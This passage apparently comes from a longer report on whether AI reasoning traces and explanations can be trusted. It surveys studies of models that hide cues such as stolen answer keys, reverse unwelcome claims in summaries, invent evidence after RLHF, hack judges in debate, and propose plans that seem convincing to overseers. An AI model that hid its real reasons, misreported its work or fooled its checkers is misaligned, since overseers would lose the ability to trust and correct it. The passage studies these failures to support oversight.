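Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. They gave models multiple-choice example questions in which the correct answer was always in the same position, then asked new questions. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to wrong answers, which cut their accuracy by as much as 36%, and their explanations almost never mentioned it. In 2025 Anthropic researchers tried six kinds of hint on newer models that write out long reasoning before they answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1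 about 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the 2025 experiment to 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 exam questions, once without a cue and once with each of six cues, for a total of 41,832 runs. Five of the cues added text to the question, and these moved the answer to the suggested wrong option in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified the trace as acknowledging the cue in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference. Young also used a second judging method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

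| Cue added to the question | Answers it changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| The opinion of a Stanford professor | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
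| An answer from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Claude judged that models most often disclosed in their traces that they had used stolen answers, and least often that they had deferred to an expert or to an earlier answer. Young suggests that safety training may encourage models to point out ethical violations. The files on a river basin contain many expert opinions and few stolen answers, so the lower rates are the relevant ones here.

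The two methods disagree most about the professor cue. The phrase search passed any trace containing a phrase like "the professor believes", whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the professor. It is hard to say whether a trace acknowledges the cue if it mentions the professor, includes a plan to solve the problem independently and then reaches the professor's wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a looser standard and possibly an updated model. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but even the generous method found more than 1,700 traces that left out what had changed the answer.

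The checker may also miss the cue's influence by reading only the final answer. Words connected with the cue appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, though a final answer usually leaves out most of the trace anyway. Either way, the authority should ask for the trace as well as the justification that comes with the recommendation.

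To run this test, the authority could add to the oracle's files a memo in which the regional minister argues for higher water prices. If the plan then relies more on prices while the explanation still cites only crops, the explanation has failed. Passing is much weaker evidence, because the test covers only an influence the authority already suspected. A cue may also affect the plan without being stated. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint slightly biases many sentences of a trace, in which case no single step would have to look wrong.

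The planted influence can also be a claim the model disbelieves. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents with the same template, one making a claim models tend to accept and the other a conflicting claim. They asked 22 versions of language models to summarise the documents. "Faithfulness" here means fidelity to the document, not to the model's own reasons. Every model reported the conflicting claims less reliably, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap. It reported 66.7% of the conflicting claims acceptably, and 10.3% when the researchers told it to reason first.

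They then sorted the traces by how the model departed from its task. In a silent departure, the trace covers structure or style and never the truth of the claim, yet the summary alters the claim. This was GPT-4o's most common failure. In a rationalised departure, the trace contains an argument that the document is misinformation, and the model then declines to report it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in 65.1% of its traces, and in 96.7% of those on safety and social topics. DeepSeek-V3 did best, with 81.3% of its traces staying neutral and leading to an accurate report.

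For a checker who reads the traces, the silent departures seem worse than the rationalised ones, though Zahraei and colleagues consider the rationalised ones more dangerous in practice because the reasoning looks responsible. When the model disputes the document in its trace, the checker can see why the summary differs from it. Such a trace may be a faithful account of a model doing the wrong job. But if the authority asks for a summary of a report that criticises the dams, and the trace is only about paragraph length, the reader has no warning that the summary has reversed the criticism.

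### Corrupting the trace

If the answer depends on the reasoning trace, damaging the trace should change the answer. Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on Claude models in 2023 by cutting traces short, paraphrasing them and inserting mistakes. They found the answer depended on the trace much more in some tasks than in others.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) connect this variation to difficulty. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. If they change 3 boxes to 7, for example, the model can continue as if there were still 3, notice the mistake and correct it, or use the 7 and get a wrong answer.

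Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, followed the inserted error in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general exam questions and 40.9% on a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Its accuracy on the uncorrupted questions fell across the same three sets, from 86.5% to 74.8% to 57.9%. On the school mathematics it nearly always reached the right answer despite the false step, so its answers mostly did not depend on the written working. Jia and Mu had corrupted the mathematics with numerical changes and the other questions with false statements, which might have explained the pattern. They therefore also made numerical changes to harder arithmetic, where Gemma followed the error 64.5% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern. The pattern was weaker in a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained specially for reasoning, which followed errors less often in general.

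These results support the best argument for trusting traces. If a model cannot solve a problem without writing down intermediate results, it has to use what it writes. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025, by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx, in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well. However, Roger and Greenblatt showed in 2023 that a model can encode its reasoning in text that looks like something else.

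Jia and Mu conclude, more pessimistically, that the trace carries no signal on easy tasks, and that on hard ones an error spreads before anyone watching the trace can intervene. That is a serious problem for a system that acts while it reasons, but much less so for the river authority, which can read the whole trace before acting.

A 40-step plan for a river basin is hard, but difficulty depends on the model, and a much stronger model may not need to write out what Gemma-2-9B had to. Some parts of a hard task are also easy. The oracle may need to write out the water balance for every year of the plan, but not why it preferred higher prices to a new reservoir.

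The corruption test shows only whether the text constrains what comes after it. A model can follow its trace from step five to step six even though an unstated influence produced step five. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* notes that a trace can be necessary for the answer and still omit information that mattered. The test can also penalize a model for reasoning well. If the model spots the planted 7 and changes it back to 3, its answer does not follow the corrupted trace.

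### Using the explanation to predict the next answer

An explanation of a choice implies something about what would have changed it. If a model gives a patient's age as its reason for diagnosing probable heart disease, its answer should be more likely to change for a younger patient than for one with slightly different cholesterol. A checker can edit the question, use the explanation to predict the new answer, and see whether the prediction is right.

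Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a measurement. They prefer it to planted cues because newer models fall for such cues less and less, which leaves nothing to measure. They gave 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, real records about patients, employees and bank customers, along with moral dilemmas, and asked for a decision and an explanation. Five other models then predicted the decision on a similar case, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

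(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If a predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the score is 0.05 / 0.20 = 25%, because the explanation removed a quarter of the errors. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations worked slightly better, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, than explanations from another model that had given the same answer. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack.

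This is the strongest positive evidence so far, but it is about averages. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The explanations were also much more useful for predicting diabetes diagnoses (43%) than moral choices (6%). Choosing between water plans involves both kinds of judgement, since the authority has to forecast crop yields and decide which farms lose water.

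*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) extends the test from tidy records to real conversations. Its system, CHIVE, collects many responses from a model and looks for strange ones. An investigating model then proposes causes for these and tests each cause by editing the prompt and sampling the answer again, usually 30 times.

A user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain some animation code containing a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator changed only the parameter names, to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. Names such as "upper" and "lower" still produced it in about 57% of responses, and a comment explaining what each number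 really did reduced it only to 73%. The rest of the animation code made no difference. Gemma had evidently responded to the names, which usually mark the ends of a range, even though it traced the arithmetic correctly in the same response.

CHIVE also found a reasoning trace that gave the wrong cause. A user asked Qwen3-8B to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, and its trace gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

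Looking inside the model would be quicker than running dozens of edits. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for this. One answers questions about a model's internal activity, another describes the activity in ordinary language, and the third breaks it into labelled features. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated whether a given edit would change a behaviour, with the transcript alone or with one of the tools. On 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, it scored 0.814 with the transcript alone and 0.810, 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. The score is the chance of ranking a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The tools did not help GPT-5.5 either, and two of them clearly lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score.

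The tools often picked up both the feature that mattered and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the tool that writes descriptions reported the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor read the model's internal activity but not alter it, because altering it would have come close to running the experiment, so the result doesn't rule out methods that intervene inside the model.

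Internal activity may be more useful for the simpler task of detecting whether a trace is unfaithful. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, trained a classifier on how a model's activity develops during a trace. On Qwen3, its balanced accuracy averaged 0.749 over five datasets, compared with about 0.575 for a language model that only read the traces and 0.5 for guessing. The classifier needs examples already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The river authority could use it to flag a suspect explanation, but would still have to find the real reason.

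Developers can also train a model to predict its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 of CHIVE's experimental results, then tested it on moral questions where the user had added an opinion. Before training, the model always said that it would have judged differently without the opinion. After training, it said so in 82% of the cases where this was true and 9% of those where it was false. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, improved less on these questions, recognising none of the true cases before training and 11% after. On CHIVE's own more varied questions, both models did nearly as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which predicted their behaviour from the same transcripts.

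Training the models to write explanations in their own words went less well. The new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were confident, specific and often wrong. The researchers also found no sign of the self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues reported, since another model with the same training data predicted Qwen3-8B's behavior as well as Qwen3-8B did. They suggest that their explanations may have done worse than those of Mayne and colleagues because of the type of task. The disagreement matters little for a checker, because even where models knew something extra about themselves, the advantage was small. An independent model that has studied the oracle's past answers should therefore predict the oracle's recommendations almost as well as the oracle itself.

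### Testing the reason for the basin plan

The river authority can test the claim about crops with this kind of experiment. Suppose the oracle gives the basin plan a 0.62 chance of success and the runner-up, which relies on new reservoirs, 0.58. It says the basin plan is better because farmers will probably switch crops, and it estimates that the plan has only a 0.2 chance if they do not. The authority then asks the same question but adds that contracts bind every farm to its present crops for the next ten years. The reservoirs should work about as well as before, so the oracle should now recommend them.

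One comparison is not enough. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a language model can give different answers, and different explanations, to an identical question. An oracle that draws a fresh set of statements for each answer could vary in the same way, so the authority might ask each version of the question 30 times. If the oracle recommends the basin plan 27 times without the contracts and 4 times with them, crop switching clearly matters to the choice. If it still recommends the plan 25 times with them, the stated reason is doubtful. For results in between, the authority could use CHIVE's rule, which counted a shift of at least 50 percentage points as a real effect, a shift of 15 or less as none, and left the rest undecided.

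The authority should also make changes that the explanation treats as irrelevant. It could move the basin plan from the top of the candidate list to the bottom, or replace the name of the consultant who drafted it. If the recommendation changes in either case, the explanation has left out a cause. The authority can also test the rival explanation, that the plan depends on government payments for irrigation equipment. It would tell the oracle that the payments stop but farmers switch crops anyway, and see whether the oracle still recommends the plan.

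If every candidate plan depends on crop switching, the basin plan may rightly stay in first place after the edit, and the authority should look for a fall in its probability instead. An edit can also change more than intended. Contracts that fix crops for ten years suggest a government that interferes in farming, which could affect the payments too. Karvonen and colleagues removed about a tenth of their claims for this reason. The experiment shows only what the recommendation depends on. Farmers may still refuse to switch crops, even if the oracle has faithfully reported its belief that they will.

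### How far the results carry over to the Scientist AI

Nobody has run these experiments on a system trained as Bengio proposes, because nobody has finished building one. The existing results come from models that learned to imitate human writing and, in most cases, then learned to give answers that people or graders liked. Some of the failures seem to come from that second stage. In the study of summaries, Tulu-3 70B began with a gap of 4.2 points between welcome and unwelcome claims. After the model was trained on which of two answers was preferable, the gap was 31.2 points, and the share of its summaries on safety topics that silently reversed the claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. The Scientist AI's training rules forbid rewards for pleasing the reader, and its training data separate what a document says from whether it is true. Both should make this failure rarer.

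The design would also change what counts as a failure in the planted-cue test. A Stanford professor's opinion is evidence, and a system that estimates probabilities should take it into account. A faithful Scientist AI would therefore often move towards the professor's answer, but it should be able to show how much weight it gave the opinion.

The mistake about the random-number function would probably carry over to a network trained purely for accuracy, because it doesn't look like an attempt to please anyone. Parameters called "max" and "min" usually do mark the ends of a range, so learning that association would generally improve the network's accuracy, and training would remove it only where it caused errors on the training data. A Predictor could likewise underestimate a plan's risks because the plan's title resembles those of plans that worked, and its probabilities could still be consistent.

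The slower route through the Explainer should pass a corruption test almost automatically, because changing a stated probability changes the average. But passing doesn't show how the network arrived at that probability. The test can't be run on a direct answer from the Predictor, because there is no trace to corrupt.

Bengio and colleagues consider a worse possibility, that some part of the network pursues its own aim and gives coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. They reply that this aim would either show up in the stated reasons or require the coordinated errors that they expect to be very rare, so their safety guarantees do not depend on fully reading a network's hidden beliefs. This argument concerns large, organised deceptions and does little to help the authority find out why a particular probability is 0.7 and not 0.5. Barez and colleagues, including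 Bengio, argue that nobody should treat a trace as a sufficient explanation without further verification.

The current evidence applies almost directly to any ordinary language model that suggests plans for the Predictor to score. Its stated reasons deserve the same suspicion as the traces in the experiments above, and the authority can already run the same edits on the model.

### When the real reason matters less

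Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it had added 36 and 59 was incomplete, but it was still a good argument that the answer is 95, and anyone who knows how to carry digits can check it. Barez and colleagues consider hidden shortcuts like this less serious than explanations that name the wrong cause, and they regard the resulting traces as useful if someone validates them.

The oracle can write the basin plan's water balance as a short program that takes rainfall, storage and demand and calculates the shortage in each year. The authority's engineers can then read the program, run it and change the inputs. Young describes a similar, earlier method by Lyu and colleagues, in which a model translates a question into code and the code produces the answer. The stated steps are then certain to be the ones that produced the answer, although they do not show why the model wrote that code. The method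 does not work for questions that cannot be written as code, such as whether farmers will trust the authority.

Faithfulness still matters wherever the argument rests on something nobody can test. If the oracle offers no data for its 0.7, the authority is relying on the network's judgement and needs to know what that judgement is based on. Faithfulness also matters when the oracle chooses between plans. A sound argument that the basin plan would end the shortages doesn't explain why the oracle preferred it to another plan that would also end them and leave people in charge of the dams. But the authority's economists can check the meter readings behind the price rise without knowing what happened inside the oracle.

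## Checking that a convincing explanation is correct

The argument for higher water prices may be wrong even if the authority's economists find it completely convincing. One cause is honest error, where the oracle faithfully reports a false belief and supports it with reasoning that sounds right to experts.

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, compared how often a language model's decisions worked with how often its reasons for them were correct. In one task, the model tried to make code run faster by choosing settings for a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. Its choices helped 72% of the time, but its reasons fitted the measurements only 41% of the time. In one case, it predicted that a change would speed up a program by reducing failed look-ups in the processor's fast memory. The program ran about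 1% faster, but the rate of failed look-ups hardly moved from 22.18%, so something unmeasured had caused the improvement.

The pattern reversed when the model chose settings for training a neural network. Its reasons fitted the measurements 90% of the time, but its choices helped only 60% of the time. In one case it correctly worked out that a new training method had made the process unstable and applied a standard remedy, but the error on new data rose from 0.77 to 1.17. Chacón Sartori suggests the two tasks differed because the model could observe a training run's errors directly but could not observe most of a processor's workings. Two tasks are too few to establish this, and the scoring of reasons could be off by 10 to 15 points. But the explanations were internally consistent in both tasks, so a reader could not have told which ones were wrong.

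A river basin is more like the processor. The authority can see flows, storage and water bills, but not what farmers intend. Suppose the oracle recommends higher water prices and explains that farmers will respond by switching crops, but they pump groundwater instead. They take less water from the river, so the explanation seems correct until the wells run dry.

### When approval selects the plan

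If people keep only the plans that checkers approve, a plan can survive because it is good or because nobody noticed its faults. The mistakes that remain therefore tend to be ones that checkers overlook, although honest mistakes have no particular tendency to be so without this selection.

An early version of this argument comes from Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky's proposal for a tool that displays plans without executing them. Armstrong imagines people asking such a tool to prevent human suffering. The most effective plan might kill everyone, but this would not be apparent from the plan itself, which would be a series of instructions to fund a certain laboratory, run a certain algorithm and email a certain politician. People would therefore depend on the tool's summary, and somebody would have to define a good summary. If a good summary is one that people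 will later agree with, the summary of a plan that alters people's minds until they agree would count as good. People also cannot pick the best of several summaries by reading them, because they do not know what the summaries describe.

Armstrong then considers a plan that starts by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. People would become suspicious after the first deaths and stop, so the plan would fail and the tool would have no reason to propose it. The plans that score well are the ones that people do not stop until it is too late, so Armstrong concludes that asking for effective plans means asking for seductive ones.

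Some commenters thought that whether the tool has an incentive to persuade its readers depends on how it scores a plan. If it predicts what will happen after people read the plan, persuading them becomes part of the plan. If it instead predicts the results of carrying out the plan, an attractive description doesn't improve the score. The training rules for the Scientist AI are meant to keep this incentive to persuade from affecting its answers.

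With a ten-year plan, however, the two kinds of prediction are hard to separate. Whether the basin plan works "if the authority adopts it" depends on whether the authority is still following it in year eight. An honest forecast gives a lower probability of success to a plan whose side effects would cause an outcry in year three than to one whose side effects stay hidden. Searching for the plan most likely to succeed can therefore favour hidden harm, even if no part of the system is trying to persuade anyone. The authority can remove this advantage by asking for the probability of success given that people carry out every step, whatever they learn on the way.

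Searching for the highest-scoring plan also favours plans that the scorer has overrated. Suppose that every candidate plan has a true success probability of 0.5, and that the scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of 10 plans will score about 0.65 and the best of 1,000 about 0.82, although all the plans are equally good. Real plans do differ, and if their true probabilities vary as much as the errors do, the top plan out of 1,000 will score about 0.96 and have a true probability of about 0.73 on average. That plan is better than the average one, but half of its apparent advantage is error. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse. A checker can correct for it by marking down high scores, but needs to know how large the errors are.

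Rare, very large errors are the most dangerous. Suppose one plan in 10,000 comes with an argument that would convince the authority's checkers regardless of the plan's merits. A search through 100 plans has about a 1% chance of including such a plan. A search through a million will include about 100, all near the top of the ranking. This is a strong objection to running a powerful search against any fixed scorer, human or machine. It hardly applies to an authority that compares a few dozen plans written by its own staff.

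### What small checking errors add up to

Suppose the checkers judge each of the 40 steps in the basin plan correctly 99% of the time. If their errors are independent, their chance of judging all 40 correctly is 0.99^40, or about 67%. If the errors are not independent, the chance could be as low as 60%, if they never made more than one error per plan, or as high as 99%, if they misjudged all 40 steps whenever they misjudged one.

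Only some of these errors are dangerous. If exactly one step is unsound, the checkers will notice it 99 times out of 100. But about a third of the time they will also object to at least one of the 39 sound steps. Each false alarm takes time and money to resolve, and checkers who have dealt with many of them may begin to dismiss objections without investigating them.

The calculation also works for whole plans. Suppose 5% of plans are harmful, and the checker misses 20% of the harmful ones and rejects 10% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 plans, 10 harmful and 855 good ones pass, so 1.2% of the approved plans are harmful. The table shows what happens if selection raises the share of harmful plans to 30%, the miss rate to 60%, or both.

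| Harmful plans offered, per 1,000 | Share of these missed | Harmful plans approved | Good plans approved | Harmful share of approved plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| 50 | 60% | 30 | 855 | 3.4% |
| 300 | 20% | 60 | 630 | 8.7% |
| 300 | 60% | 180 | 630 | 22% |

The last figure is so high because the effects of the two changes multiply. A checker who had carefully tested the old procedure and found a 1.2% failure rate would not know that the rate had risen to 22%.

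The miss rate can rise this much without any training. If the authority returns rejected plans for revision and each version has an independent 20% chance of being approved, a harmful plan will be approved within four attempts with probability 1 − 0.8^4, or 59%. Good plans can be revised too, but only one in ten is rejected the first time. The authority should therefore count how many times each plan has been resubmitted.

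*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes two ways a check can fail: the check may pass a false claim, or the person may carry it out incorrectly. If the first happens 10% of the time and the second 5%, a false claim gets through at most 15% of the time. Three independent checks would reduce this to about 0.3%. But if all three checkers share a blind spot that lets a claim through, the second and third checks add almost nothing, and a search for claims that get past the checkers will tend to find these.

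### How well people judge AI explanations

In the basin example the checkers are right 99% of the time, but experiments with real people have produced much lower figures. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations help people spot wrong answers they cannot check for themselves. They gave each of 125 high-school graduates eight hard science and mathematics problems from an engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers. Four of each participant's eight answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers, and four other groups also saw explanations, a different kind for each group. Participants earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

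| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

A one-sided argument made people accept more answers, both correct and wrong. Arguments for and against did best at helping them reject wrong answers. People who saw a reasoning trace accepted many more correct answers and no more wrong ones, a better result than Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces persuade without informing. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of seven percentage points could easily be chance. In any case, the improvement was small. Half of all the answers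 were wrong, as were 41% of the answers people accepted after seeing both sides.

People were also poor judges of which explanations had helped them. When participants said a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and their judgments of it were right 56% of the time. When they found the trace unhelpful, their judgments were right 67% of the time, mainly because most of those answers were wrong and they had become suspicious. They called the one-sided arguments helpful most often, although a different model had written these afterwards without access to the original reasoning.

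In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time, and some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanations had no detectable effect on participants' accuracy, but they made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, so they had a chance to notice when the explanations misled them, whereas the river authority would have to wait ten years for the same information.

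People have some ability to tell good advice from bad. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer before they saw the AI's suggestion. They switched to the suggestion 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. However, a checker who accepts about a third of the wrong suggestions cannot be the only safeguard on a dam.

Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than people in conversation, and one by Danry and colleagues in which deliberately misleading explanations convinced people more than accurate ones. Other work they review, including a 2025 study by Bai and colleagues, suggests that logical arguments persuade people more than emotional messages do. This is a problem for anyone who demands reasons from an oracle as protection against manipulation,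 because reasons seem to persuade people best.

### Training a system on human approval

Nobody had trained the models in these experiments specifically to convince the people judging them. The best-known test of such training is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to produce answers that score well with a second model trained to imitate human ratings. Wen and colleagues trained small language models this way to answer questions about long stories, using two different rating models. For programming, they used a simpler reward based on whether a program passed the two easiest tests.

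They then gave people three minutes to judge the answer to each story question and ten minutes to judge each program. After training, people approved the models' work more often, though it was barely more accurate. The table shows how often people judged wrongly before and after training.

| Task | All judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, rating model trained on general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
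| Story questions, rating model trained for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Before training, a model defending a wrong answer might argue for one option and end up supporting the other, which readers noticed. After training, its arguments were consistent and it invented more believable evidence. In one case it supported a claim about scientific publishing with made-up statistics, which the judge cited as the reason for agreeing. The programs became harder to read, so judges relied on running a few tests of their own. One faulty program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's full tests. The version written before training passed 58.3% of the full tests but usually failed the first test a judge tried.

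Later work casts doubt on how general this result is. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the experiment's code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The rating models had not seen the stories, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with general preferences, using a newer model and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they found no sign that the model was exploiting its rater. They did not repeat the experiment with human judges or rerun the programming task, where the code had cut short about a third of the problem descriptions.

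The original figures are therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary training does. They are more informative about cases where approval cannot depend on the truth because the rater lacks the facts. Consistent with this, when Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for actual correctness, it became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. The river authority can check claims about meter readings against the meters, so its approval of them will tend to favour accurate ones, but it has nothing to check claims about how farmers will behave in year nine against. If its approvals became training data, the oracle would learn mainly to make those predictions sound right.

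### Two systems arguing before a judge

In debate, the oracle defends its answer, another AI system attacks it, and a person or a weaker AI decides who is right. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that a judge who could not evaluate the whole answer could still settle a narrow dispute within it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value, the author defends it by tracing through the code, and eventually they disagree only about the version of a single library. The judge can look that up without reading the rest of the program. In the river basin, a critic might attack step 12, the price rise. The oracle would cite the fall in farm water use after an earlier price rise, and the critic might reply that it rained heavily that year, which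 anyone at the authority can check.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on debate from before 2026, which had mixed results. Debate helped judges when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. In early experiments, short debates without full access to the text did not help. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently work better than having the judge answer without one. One 2026 study found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. An oracle that has read every record of the basin meets these conditions better than most systems in the experiments did.

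Carro and colleagues tested people who began with an opinion. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The five experiments collected judgements from 507 people, each of whom saw only one debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI argued for one of the two statements and answered the judge's questions, accuracy did not really change (51.3% before, 48.8% after). A weighted vote among several judges did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

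This is good evidence that an opponent helps people more than a lone adviser does. The result is also sobering, because random guessing would be right 50% of the time. However, the researchers chose judges so that about half started with a mistaken belief, which made the starting accuracy unusually low, and better-informed judges with more time might do much better. Replacing people with AI judges did not reliably help. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The reverse was true in panels of different kinds of judge.

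Debaters can also exploit a judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged arguments that targeted common reasoning errors. Judges who relied on physical evidence were among the most accurate, but no way of reasoning protected judges from the biases. An opponent could in principle expose the trick, but the judge would still have to recognise that the opponent is right.

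Developers can also use debate during training, to stop a model from learning to fool its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one player writes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and an AI judge decides. RLAIF is RLHF with an AI in place of the human raters. The models exploited their judge less than under the standard method. Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment in which debate training improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. A critic rewarded for convincing the judge has an incentive to invent faults as well as find real ones.

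A larger difference in ability makes all of this harder. In a comparison described in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had the highest success rate of four supervision methods, but every method became less reliable as the supervised system grew stronger. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even debaters who are truthful and follow the rules may use the transcript to pass on information they should not reveal. In a dispute about dam security, for instance, a truthful critic might have to publish the weakness it has found.

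### Flaws that nobody can locate

Debate has a deeper problem with long arguments, because both debaters may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test can show that the number is not prime, but no known method for ordinary computers can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. One of these claims must be false. The honest debater cannot tell which, so he picks a range at random and probably picks a true claim. If he does pick the right range, his opponent divides it into ten again.

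Researchers first encountered such obfuscated arguments in experiments with human debaters, which Barnes described in 2020. The basin plan could easily contain one. The oracle might support "no town will run out of water" with separate claims about 10,000 combinations of weather, demand and equipment failure. A critic might use its own model to show that a town runs dry in at least one combination, but finding that combination could take more computing power than the critic has.

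An earlier protocol, from 2024, avoided the problem by making the debater write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. This gives up much of the benefit of debate, which is that the judge has to read only a small part of the argument. In the 2025 protocol, Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice must then choose an estimate that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The further off Bob is, the larger her reward. Humans judge only the last and smallest claim.

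In the example with primes, Bob gives Alice's main claim a probability near zero because he has run the quick test. He gives each of the ten smaller claims a probability of 0.9, since he expects exactly one to be false but does not know which. Alice does not know either, so she probably picks a true one, and Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she then divides that range into ten, he gives each part 0.99 and is off by only 0.01. She earns almost nothing, even though Bob never finds the flaw. The new rules require Alice to find an error in Bob's estimates, so he no longer loses just because he cannot locate the error in her argument.

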